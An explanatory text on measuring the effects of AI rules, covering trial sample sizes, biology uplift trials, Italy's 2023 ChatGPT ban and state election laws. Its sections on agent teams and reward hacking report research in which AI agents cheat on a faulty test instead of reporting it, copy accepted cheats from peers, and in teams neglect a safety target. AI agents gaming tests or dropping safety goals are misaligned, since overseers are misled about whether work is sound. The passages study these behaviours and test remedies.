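| Access to a model | Volunteers | Tasks completed | The group without access uses AI anyway |
| Inspections | Firms | Accidents or violations | Uninspected firms hear about the inspections and improve too |
| Rules for teams of AI agents | Runs of a team | Rule-breaking or safety scores | The result holds for only one model or task |

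Even inspections can be randomised. California's workplace safety regulator already chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random. In a 2012 study, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones and found that inspections cut injuries by 9.4%. A regulator of hiring software could choose firms to audit in the same way.

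Researchers can't randomly assign national laws, treaties or licences for the most advanced models. No parliament would decide by lottery whether to regulate AI, and countries choose whether to sign treaties. Licensing would cover only a dozen or so developers, and each reacts to what the others do.

Officials can still randomise how they administer a law. New York City could send a reminder about bias audits to a random half of employers, then count how many in each half publish an audit. This would measure the effect of the reminder, not the law.

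### How large a trial must be

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To compare two proportions, p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance standard and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power.

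Suppose 40% of people believe a false news item, and a label might cut this to 35%. The term in square brackets is 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.4675, and the squared difference is 0.05² = 0.0025. Each group therefore needs 7.85 × 0.4675/0.0025, or about 1,468 people. Five percentage points is this trial's minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect it would find with the stated power. Other choices give other sizes:

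| Fall in belief | Significance standard | Power | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 35% | 5% | 80% | 1,468 |
| 40% to 35% | 5% | 90% | 1,965 |
| 40% to 35% | 0.5% | 80% | 2,490 |
| 40% to 37.5% | 5% | 80% | 5,958 |

If half of the users overlook a label, an average effect of 5 points shrinks to 2.5, and a trial designed to detect 5 points will probably miss it. Detecting an effect half as large requires a sample roughly four times as large.

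The formula also applies only when the lottery assigns people one by one. If it assigns whole groups, such as offices, the sample size must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ measures how alike people in the same group are. With 30 people per office and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 2.45, so the label trial would need about 3,600 people on each side.

A trial of frontier licensing would also be too small to be useful. With seven licensed developers and seven unlicensed ones, it could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a fall from 80% to 20% in the share of developers that skip a safety test.

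### Labels on AI content and human review

Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested labels on headlines in two pre-registered experiments, published in 2024, with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" made people rate it as less accurate and made them less willing to share it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline "false". But the "AI-generated" label lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones, whether a person or an AI had written them.

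This would have looked like a success in a trial that used only false headlines. People testing a labelling rule should therefore include true items and decide beforehand how large a drop in belief in them is acceptable.

One of the most realistic trials of human oversight took place in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly selected cases, the judge saw an algorithm's risk scores and recommendation before setting bail. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases and reported in 2025 that the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail. The algorithm's recommendations were worse than the judge's decisions. These results support keeping a human in charge of bail, but they give no clear evidence that the algorithm helps the human.

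In bail cases, nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if released, so it is hard to tell which decisions were wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors in the advice people receive. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. A law that requires human review without specifying who does it could therefore achieve very little.

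### Does AI access help novices with hazardous tasks?

Several companies' safety frameworks tie safeguards to whether a model would help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Researchers call this help "uplift" and measure it by comparing novices who have AI with novices who have only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. Researchers randomly assigned 77 novices to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to have only the internet. The novices worked alone on hands-on biology tasks for eight weeks, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. In the AI group, 4 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the internet group.

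The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no clear effect, but it could not rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, which suggests a smaller benefit.

The trial also shows why researchers should analyse participants in the groups they were randomly assigned to. Twenty-five participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. On one individual task, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level. Among people who attended regularly, the figures were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. But attendance was not random, so the second difference could reflect who kept attending as well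 as the effect of AI.

A trial on computer-based tasks produced a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) asked 57 novices to answer difficult biology questions and solve design problems. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and more than 17% with it. The study was only partly randomised, because ten participants alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order.

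Both results can be true, because AI models of 2025 were good at answering written questions, but laboratory work also takes manual skill and the ability to notice when advice is wrong. A legislator who wants to know whether AI makes biological attacks easier should give more weight to the laboratory trial, because it measures something closer to the actual harm.

### Rules for teams of AI agents

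Companies now give work to teams of AI agents, AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. Researchers can give such a team the kinds of rules a regulator might impose on a firm, such as requiring it to appoint a safety officer or have its members review each other's work.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but no software could do both. The safety score was the share of cases caught. Each combination of model and rules was run about 30 times.

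Teams without special rules usually caught fewer cases than a single agent using the same model. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, and about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It was 5 points or less for the other two models. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on an ordinary team, averaged over the models.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Clear at the 5% standard? |
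|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | No |
| Written safety document | 15.2 | Yes |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | Yes |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | Yes |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | Yes |

The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. Having a lead worked well with three models but unevenly with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1, while combining the lead with the document worked with all five. Peer review did not close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Group chat helped somewhat with two models. Its average effect was unclear, but with so few runs, that is only weak evidence that it does nothing.

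In a second task, the teams built a news recommender that had to balance reducing misinformation against increasing page views. The lead and document were again the most reliable arrangement, although with Opus 4.6 the team still scored 8 points below a single agent. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest here, at 3 points. A company therefore can't assume that a model that works safely in a team on one task will do so on another.

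A higher safety score also cost more, and catching 27 of the 28 sepsis cases in the test would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The experiment shows that a safety lead changed which goal the team favoured, but not that the team built better software.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to diffusion of responsibility, in which each team member leaves problems for someone else. They used an AI model to check whether anyone in a team had tested the finished software, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Adjusting for these three behaviours cut the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task from 24 points to 4. The researchers assigned the team's rules but not these behaviours, so the adjusted comparison could be confounded. The AI model also had access to each run's final result when it classified the behaviour. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it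 is weaker than the evidence that a safety lead helps.

### How cheating spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 pre-registered experiments on how agents respond to each other's cheating. Each programming task came with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The rules prohibited cheating by writing code just to pass the test, and required agents to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task.

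Vaid's total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once per round, so two experiments with only 2,700 agents account for 10,391 of it. About 80% of the total comes from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Ninety-four percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% after seeing only honest work. These figures seem to come from teams whose shared records filled up naturally, so the agents who saw a cheat may have had problems on which cheating was easier. A later experiment avoided this by planting the cheat. Cheating by gpt-5.6-luna then rose from 44% with no accepted cheat on the record to 96% with one. The effect is still very large, but it is 52 points instead of 90.

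Other experiments tested possible remedies:

- Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.
- An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat also cheated.
- After a warning from an honest agent, 82% of agents cheated if the record had accepted the cheat, and 20% if it carried no label.

These results suggest that companies should check an agent's work before other agents can see it, and that a warning works best before the system has accepted the cheat.

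Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. By the fourth round after the planted cheat, 30% of agents were cheating on the first problem in the networks with silent honest agents, compared with 12% in those with honest agents who posted warnings. Each network received a single condition, so this comparison has far less statistical power than one that assigned thousands of agents individually. On a second problem, no agent cheated in any network.

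### From AI agents to real organisations

Tests on agents are cheap because researchers don't have to recruit, train or pay anyone. METR (2026) puts the cost of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year. A team of agents can repeat the same task many times, with one sentence changed between conditions. Copies of one model start out identical, so they don't differ in experience or motivation as people do.

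That similarity also limits the results' external validity, the extent to which they hold for other people, places and times. In a human organisation, an employee who acts as safety lead may fear for her job or defer to a senior colleague, and a manager may overrule her. The agents faced none of these pressures, and their instructions guaranteed the lead's authority. Firms also employ people who think differently from each other, so one person may notice what eight others miss.

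The findings do not even hold for every AI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while most OpenAI models usually copied the cheat. A rule for human safety officers would need its own trial, perhaps one that randomly assigns real project teams to work with or without a safety lead.

The results are much more useful for rules about AI agents themselves. A company that plans to use a team of agents can run the same test on its own models and tasks before deployment, and a regulator could ask to see the results. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

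### How these trials fail

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for trials that give people access to AI and lists ways such trials go wrong. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, but recent uplift trials illustrate several of the problems it lists.

Low power is the most common problem. One example in the guidelines is a trial with 30 people per group looking for a moderate effect, defined as 0.4 standard deviations. Such a trial would detect the effect about a third of the time at the usual 5% significance threshold, and about 10% of the time at the 0.5% threshold that the guidelines recommend for new claims. Many uplift trials are smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies with 8, 10 and 30 participants.

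Small trials already influence decisions about releasing models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared the company's new model with a rival, Kimi K3, as a planning aid for novices. Reflection concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift", citing the small sample and an extreme result from one participant. But a small sample is a reason to doubt that conclusion, since the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

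Reflection's trial also had an unclear baseline. Comparing a new AI model with an available one can show whether the new one adds risk, but not how much either helps compared with having no AI, because both could help a lot and by the same amount.

A wrong guess about the baseline can leave an otherwise well-designed trial too small. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI, which required about 75 people per group. The internet group's actual rate was 6.6%. At that baseline, a trial would need about 320 people per group to have 80% power to detect a doubling. Expert advice might not have helped, because the virologists surveyed for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) gave a median forecast of 30% for the internet group. A larger pilot study would have been a better guide.

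Models also become outdated before the results appear. METR notes that developers launched four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. The trial is therefore good evidence about AI in mid-2025 but could understate what novices can do with AI now. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each new model.

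Participants can also differ from the people the policy concerns. In the laboratory trial, 81% were undergraduates, who worked alone for set hours with equipment and materials provided. Someone planning an attack might have more time and determination, but would also have to obtain the equipment without being caught. The trial also provides little evidence on whether AI helps trained scientists, who may be more dangerous than novices.

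Even a perfect uplift trial measures only laboratory skill, so people have to judge how that skill affects the risk of catastrophe. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters and experts for the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Among those who answered again after learning the trial's results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

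## Natural experiments: using bans and laws as tests

Governments don't assign AI laws at random, but laws and bans still affect some people and not others. In April 2023, software developers in Milan had no official access to ChatGPT, while developers in Lyon could use it as before. Such an event is a natural experiment if the researcher doesn't control it and the people it affects are comparable to those it doesn't. Unlike random assignment, it doesn't make the two groups alike, so the researcher has to defend the comparison and look for signs that it is wrong.

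### Comparing changes instead of levels

The usual method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the exposed group over the same period. The calculation uses only four numbers, one for each group before and after the law. The invented figures below show the gap in interview rates between white and Black applicants, in percentage points, before and after New York City began requiring bias audits of hiring software.

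| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | 8 | 5 | −3 |
| Similar city without the law | 7 | 6 | −1 |

The estimated effect of the law is −3 − (−1) = −2 points. Comparing only New York before and after the law would give a reduction of 3 points, including the 1 point by which the gap probably would have shrunk anyway. Comparing the two cities only in the second year would give 1 point, because New York started with the larger gap.

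The calculation depends on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the law, the exposed group would have changed by as much as the comparison group did. In the earlier notation, the average change in Y0 must be the same in both groups, but the two cities can start with different gaps.

Nobody can observe what New York's gap would have been without the law, so nobody can check this assumption directly. Researchers look for evidence against it instead:

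- They compare earlier trends. If New York's gap had already been shrinking by 3 points a year and the other city's by 1, the 2-point "effect" would only continue the old pattern.
- They run a placebo test with a false date, pretending that the law began a year earlier. An "effect" at that date means the design is faulty.
- They run a placebo test on an outcome that the law should not change, such as interview rates for jobs where employers use no software.
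- They replace the comparison city with others and see whether the answer holds.

A study can pass all of these checks and still reach the wrong conclusion. A small study may miss a difference in earlier trends, just as it may miss a real effect. Trends can also run in parallel for years and then separate in the month the law starts for an unrelated reason, such as a large local employer changing how it recruits.

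The estimated effect also depends on the scale. If the gap falls from 8 to 6 points in one city and from 4 to 3 in the other, difference-in-differences gives an effect of −1 point. In percentage terms, both gaps fell by a quarter, so the effect is zero. Trends can't usually be parallel on both scales, so researchers should choose one before they see the results.

### Laws that start at different times or stop at a line

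When states adopt similar laws in different years, each new law provides another comparison, so one state's unusual year matters less. This is called staggered adoption, and economists used it to study restaurant hygiene grades in California. Laws on AI content in elections fit this pattern. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) lists 26 states that passed one: Texas in 2019, three states in 2023, sixteen in 2024 and six in 2025.

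The standard statistical model for such data gives every state and every year its own baseline. Its estimates can be wrong if a law's effect grows over time, because it also uses states that already have a law as comparisons for states that have just passed one. For example, a law might cut AI content by 2 points in its first year and by 4 in its second. State A's law starts in 2023 and State B's in 2024. Between those years, AI content falls by 2 points in B and by another 2 in A. Comparing B with A therefore gives an effect of zero, even though the law works in both states. Newer methods avoid this by comparing B only with states that have no law yet.

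Other laws apply only on one side of a fixed threshold, so researchers can compare cases just on either side of it (a method called regression discontinuity). Arizona, for example, requires labels on deceptive AI content only in the 90 days before an election. A campaign 91 days from an election is much like one 89 days from it, except that the law covers only the second. A researcher could plot the daily share of unlabelled AI content, fit one line to the days before the rule applies and another to the days after it takes effect, and measure the jump between them at day 90. States without a 90-day rule would serve as a placebo test, since they should show no jump.

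Comparing cases on either side of a legal cutoff works only if people can't easily choose their side. Campaigns could post their deceptive material on day 91, which would produce a jump at the cutoff without reducing the total amount. Developers can also choose how much compute to use, and very few models are close to 10^26 FLOP. New York's $500 million revenue threshold is harder to avoid, but too few AI developers have revenues near it for a comparison.

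### Three studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban

In March 2023, a security flaw let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Italy's data protection authority then found that OpenAI was breaking privacy law, and on 31 March OpenAI blocked users in Italy. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

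Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, explain why Italy's ban on ChatGPT was an unusually good natural experiment. The regulator gave no warning, so companies could not prepare. It acted because of privacy law, not economic conditions in Italy. ChatGPT was also already popular there, so losing access could affect companies.

Three studies measured the effect on software developers using public records from GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, and each got a different result.

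| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,193 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time window | 2 working days before, 2 after | 4 working days before, 4 after | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after |
| Main outcome | Whether a user released software that day | Whether a user produced anything that day | Number of contributions per week |
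| Overall result | 50% fall, for users who list an organisation | No clear change | 6.4% fall |
| Newer users | No clear change | Gain of about 10% at first | 15.2% fall |

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the Monday and Tuesday after Italy's ban on ChatGPT with the same days a week earlier. Their abstract reports that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50%. Output here is the chance that a developer published a release (a finished version of a program for others to download) on a given day. The ban cut that chance by 1.2 percentage points, from 2.4%.

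The fall in releases appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Those users showed no clear change on the study's three broader measures of activity, and users without an organisation showed no clear change on any of the four measures. One significant result from eight tests is weaker evidence than one from a single test, because running more tests makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in releases runs from roughly 10% to 90%, and the effect had disappeared by the Wednesday of that week.

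The study does include a good placebo test. ChatGPT doesn't help with some GitHub activities, such as adding a member to a project, and the ban had almost no effect on these.

A year later the same researchers replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They found no clear overall change in whether developers produced anything on a given day. The estimate is a rise of about 3%, with an interval from a 4% fall to a 9% rise. But the chance that a developer did one routine task, closing an "issue" such as a reported bug, fell by about a third, from 1.4% a day.

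Less experienced users (those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later) became more productive without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of the changes they suggested. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the tool may have misled beginners. They cite a study by Samia Kabir and colleagues in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong, and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

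Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They counted each user's weekly contributions, which included new projects, saved changes to code and proposed changes to other people's projects. Contributions fell by 6.4% during the ban (95% confidence interval about 2% to 10%) and recovered after it. They fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users, while more experienced users showed no clear change.

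### Why the answers differ

The 50% figure is the easiest to explain because it describes one rare event in one group of users over two days. It should not appear in a debate as the ban's effect on Italian programming.

The two later studies are harder to reconcile. The length of the period studied can't be the main reason they differ, although Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to capture how software projects develop. In their own week-by-week results, the largest fall, 7.9%, came in the first week of the ban, which includes the four days in which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall fall.

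The outcome measure may explain more. A developer who saves ten changes a day before the ban and eight a day during it has cut her output by 20%, but a measure that records only whether she did anything that day shows no change. A count also gives more weight to the busiest developers. But Kreitmeir and Raschky report a similar pattern when they use counts, so the outcome measure probably isn't the whole explanation either.

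The two studies also used different comparison countries, and only one matched Italian users with similar users abroad. One defined inexperienced users as the newer half, and the other as the newest quarter. Neither paper tests both definitions and both outcomes on the same data. Doing so would show which choice reverses the result for beginners.

Both studies passed their checks on earlier trends, but Bonabi and colleagues' check was more demanding. Kreitmeir and Raschky checked trends over only the few days before the ban, though they also ran placebo tests for the previous week and the week before Easter 2022, which mostly found no effect. Bonabi and colleagues tested seven earlier weeks, and none differed significantly from the last week before the ban.

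Even so, their weekly estimates drift downwards. Relative to the comparison group, Italian output was about 6% higher in the first two weeks of the study than in the last week before the ban. This affects the result:

- With the last week before the ban set at 1, the eight weeks before the ban average 1.018 and the four weeks of the ban average 0.953. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.936, the reported fall of 6.4%.
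- The last four weeks before the ban average 0.993. With only those weeks as the baseline, the ratio is 0.960, a fall of 4%.

More than a third of the reported effect depends on the earliest weeks. The recovery after 28 April is evidence that some of the effect is real, because a steady decline would have continued.

Developers could also get around the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. If a third did, a true loss of 9% from losing ChatGPT would show up as 6%. Kreitmeir and Raschky found in 2023 that Italian searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day of the ban, as did the use of hard-to-block connections to Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out VPNs by looking only at the first week, assuming few people had one yet, but the search data suggest that many people were getting one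 that week.

The papers disagree about which other AI tools Italians could use during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky write in 2024 that the chatbots Bard and Claude were still available. Bonabi and colleagues say that neither was available in Europe at the time, and Bertomeu and colleagues also date Bard's European launch to July 2023. Developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code. If many had switched to it, output should have fallen much less in the programming languages that Copilot supports. It fell by 5.2% in those languages and by 8.5% in others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

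All three studies calculate their margins of error as if each developer were a separate test, but the ban applied to Italy as a whole. Anything else that affected developers across Italy that week would also affect the results, and a larger sample of developers wouldn't fix this. With only three comparison countries, Italy would show the largest change one time in four by chance, even if the ban had no effect. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than the published margins of error.

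Bertomeu and colleagues used share prices instead of code. During the ban, Italian firms whose work ChatGPT could do or assist lost about 9% of their value relative to less exposed firms. This estimate also takes into account a comparison with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly. Exposed firms can lose value relative to others without a loss to the economy. If exposed firms fall by 5% and the others rise by 4%, the difference is 9 points, but total market value may barely change.

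Based on these studies, the four-week block probably did not cause a large, lasting loss of programming output, but it is unclear whether beginners gained or lost. The block applied to a 2023 chatbot. Developers now hand whole tasks to AI agents, so a similar ban today could do much more damage.

### State laws on AI in election campaigns

Of the 26 state laws on AI in elections, those in Texas and Minnesota prohibit certain content, and the other 24 require labels. Most cover only "materially deceptive" content, such as a fake video of an opponent. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested whether candidates used less AI-generated content once their state had such a law.

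The researchers began with 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office between 2023 and 2025, and collected text and images from their campaign websites, X posts and emails. They used detection software to estimate how much of each candidate's material came from AI, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The average in 2024 was about 0.06.

The test of the laws covers only 7,175 candidates, mainly because the rest had no material to score. It compares candidates in each state before and after that state's law, using candidates in other states to account for year-to-year changes. Only 14 states changed status during the study, so nearly all the information about the laws comes from them.

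| Candidates | Number | Estimated effect of a law | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,175 | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | 817 | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | 6,205 | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal | 144 | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

The result for all candidates includes zero, so the study found no clear overall effect. How much this tells a legislator depends on the minimum detectable effect, which anyone can work out from the published interval:

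- The interval is 0.023 + 0.059 = 0.082 wide. A 95% interval spans 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is 0.082/3.92, or about 0.021.
- For 80% power at the usual 5% standard, the minimum detectable effect is (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.021, or about 0.059.

This study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a law's effect only if the law had eliminated nearly all AI content from campaigns, lowering the average score from 0.06 to almost zero. The interval is consistent with laws having halved AI content or increased it by a third.

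The federal estimate of −0.035 means a fall of 0.035 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is more than half of the average. Gueorguieva and colleagues transformed the scores before analysing them and describe the results as approximately proportional differences, which would make this a fall of 3.5%. But the transformation hardly alters numbers this small, and the estimate is also −0.035 without it.

A realistic effect would be much smaller than the study could detect. If a tenth of campaigns' AI content were deceptive and a law eliminated all of it, the average score would fall by only 0.006. Detecting that would take a standard error about a tenth of the study's, which usually requires a hundred times as much data, but there are only fifty states. Measuring deceptive content directly would be better, including in video, which the study left out.

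The federal result has serious problems as evidence that the laws worked. Of the 956 federal candidates in the paper's planned sample, 938 ran in 2024. A before-and-after comparison needs candidates from both sides of a law's start date, and for federal races these come largely from a few special elections. When the researchers used another field in their data to decide which candidates a law covered, the estimate changed from −0.035 to −0.063. An effect that large would mean that laws against deceptive content had eliminated almost all AI content in federal campaigns, which is hard to believe.

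The paper's summary also reports "no effect on state or municipal races", but the data don't support so strong a statement. The state estimate, −0.026, is close to the federal one, and the gap between them is well within the margin of error. The municipal estimate is based on 144 candidates, too few to rule out a large effect in either direction.

A second model in the same paper gives the opposite sign. It estimates that AI content was slightly higher among candidates in states with a law, by 0.003 for disclosure laws and 0.009 for prohibitions, both statistically significant. This model relies more on comparisons between states. States where campaigns already used a lot of AI may have been more likely to legislate, which would make the laws appear to increase AI use. Gueorguieva and colleagues warn that even the results of their before-and-after model "are not evidence that the laws caused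 candidates to change their behavior".

The paper's descriptive findings are stronger. The researchers collected website text from more than 6,500 candidates and found only one campaign website that disclosed using AI. They also checked a random sample of 505 X posts with images that the software had flagged as AI-made. None carried a disclosure from the candidate or the platform, so the true disclosure rate among such posts is probably below 1%.

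These counts don't show that candidates broke the law. Many of them ran in states without a disclosure law, and the researchers did not judge which images were deceptive. Some of the flagged images may not have come from AI. In a check on 340 images from an earlier study, the software wrongly flagged about 10% of those labelled as real. It flagged only 6.1% of the campaign images, so false alarms could account for a large share of those flags.

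### Why AI laws are harder to study than a sudden ban

Italy's ban came without warning, applied by location and ended within a month. Most AI laws differ in ways that make a natural experiment less reliable.

**Few places adopt these laws.** The EU's AI Act is a single event, and only three American states have frontier-AI laws. Studying more companies or users within those places doesn't help much, for the same reason that adding developers didn't help in Italy.

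**Companies act before a law takes effect**, which is called anticipation. Imagine a state with 100 incidents in the year before a bill passes, 80 in the year it passes and 70 in the year it takes effect, while a comparison state stays at 100. A researcher who uses the year the bill passes as the baseline will find a fall of 10 incidents instead of 30. New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and companies must comply from January 2027, so 2026 is a poor baseline. A study should use 2024 or earlier, before companies knew that the Act would become law.

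**A law in one place also changes global products elsewhere.** If California's law prevents 10 incidents there, and the same safety measures prevent 8 in Texas, the difference-in-differences estimate of the law's effect is only 2. The larger this spillover, the smaller the estimate. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing outcomes that depend on location, such as whether a state's hospitals tell patients that they use AI.

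**The technology changes at the same time as the law.** The average AI score of state senate candidates rose from 0.024 in 2023 to 0.089 in 2025. That rise of 0.065 is almost twice the federal estimate, the largest of the election study's main estimates for the laws. Difference-in-differences removes this growth only if it was the same in states with and without a law. That may not hold, because states with many technology workers may both adopt AI faster and regulate it sooner.

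**Legislators act where the problem is worst**, which can bias a study in either direction. Comparing states with each other can make laws look harmful, because the states that pass them already had more trouble. Laws can also look more effective than they are when a study compares a state with its own past. A state that legislates after a year with unusually many deepfake scandals will probably have fewer the next year, even if the law has no effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and several years of earlier data help reveal it.

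### Costs are easier to measure than the harms a rule prevents

The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018, so researchers have had much longer to study it than any AI law. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They report that the law drove out about a third of available apps and cut the arrival of new ones by 47%. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the research, adds that the number of successful new apps fell by more than 40%.

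Janßen and colleagues then used an economic model of the app market to estimate that consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay, would fall by 32% in the long run.

Janßen and colleagues had no proper comparison group. The GDPR covers any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based, and they acknowledge that this makes unaffected apps hard to find. They therefore relied heavily on the timing of the changes. But the EU had passed the law in 2016, and their own theory predicts that some developers would hold back new apps before it took effect.

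Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, suggest another explanation for the timing, which is that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps during 2018, for the first time on such a scale. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from its store on a single day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store was subject to the same law but lost only about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters, much as it had before.

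The GDPR also applied to apps in Apple's store, so the store is not an unexposed comparison group. It can still test the explanation, because a law that drives out a third of apps should have done visible damage in both stores. But the test isn't conclusive. Apple charges developers $99 a year, while Google charges $25 once, so Google's store had probably collected more abandoned apps that a new legal duty could push out.

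Developers' own accounts suggest that the GDPR had some effect. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers and found that one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already built. Kollnig and Binns accept that the law may have made some apps unviable, but they argue that nobody can separate its effect from that of Google's purge without Google's records of what it removed.

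The law's benefits are even harder to measure. Researchers with the right data can count missing apps, but people rarely know when a company has misused their data, and nobody records the misuse that a law prevented. Researchers therefore have to use a proxy, such as how much data apps collect. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive after the GDPR, though this partly continued an earlier trend. Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021), in *Before and after GDPR*, studied nearly two million Android apps and found limited change in third-party tracking, in which apps pass data about their users' behaviour to other companies.

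These findings are evidence against the claim that the GDPR sharply reduced tracking in apps. They don't measure the law's whole benefit, because it also gives people rights to see and delete their data. Janßen and colleagues didn't estimate the value of privacy, so their 32% covers only the law's cost. A legislator who reads it as the law's overall effect assumes that the unmeasured benefit is zero.

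The research on Italy's ban has the same gap. Four papers estimated how much the ban hurt developers or investors. None measured how many children the new age checks kept off ChatGPT, or how many people used their new right to object to OpenAI training on their data.

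## Does disclosure improve safety?

Local Law 144, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all rely on disclosure, as do most state laws on AI in election campaigns. Their supporters argue that publishing information about AI makes it safer or fairer. Publication can do this only by leading to other events, any of which may not happen. The table splits the claim into five causal links, using Local Law 144 as the example.

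| Link | Under Local Law 144 | Evidence from AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| The company publishes | Employers post a bias audit and tell candidates about the software | Several counts of published documents |
| Someone reads it | Job seekers find the audit and understand it | One study with students acting as job seekers |
| Someone acts on it | Applicants avoid the employer, or officials investigate | Isolated cases |
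| The company changes | The employer switches to fairer software | Isolated cases |
| Harm falls | Discrimination in hiring declines | None |

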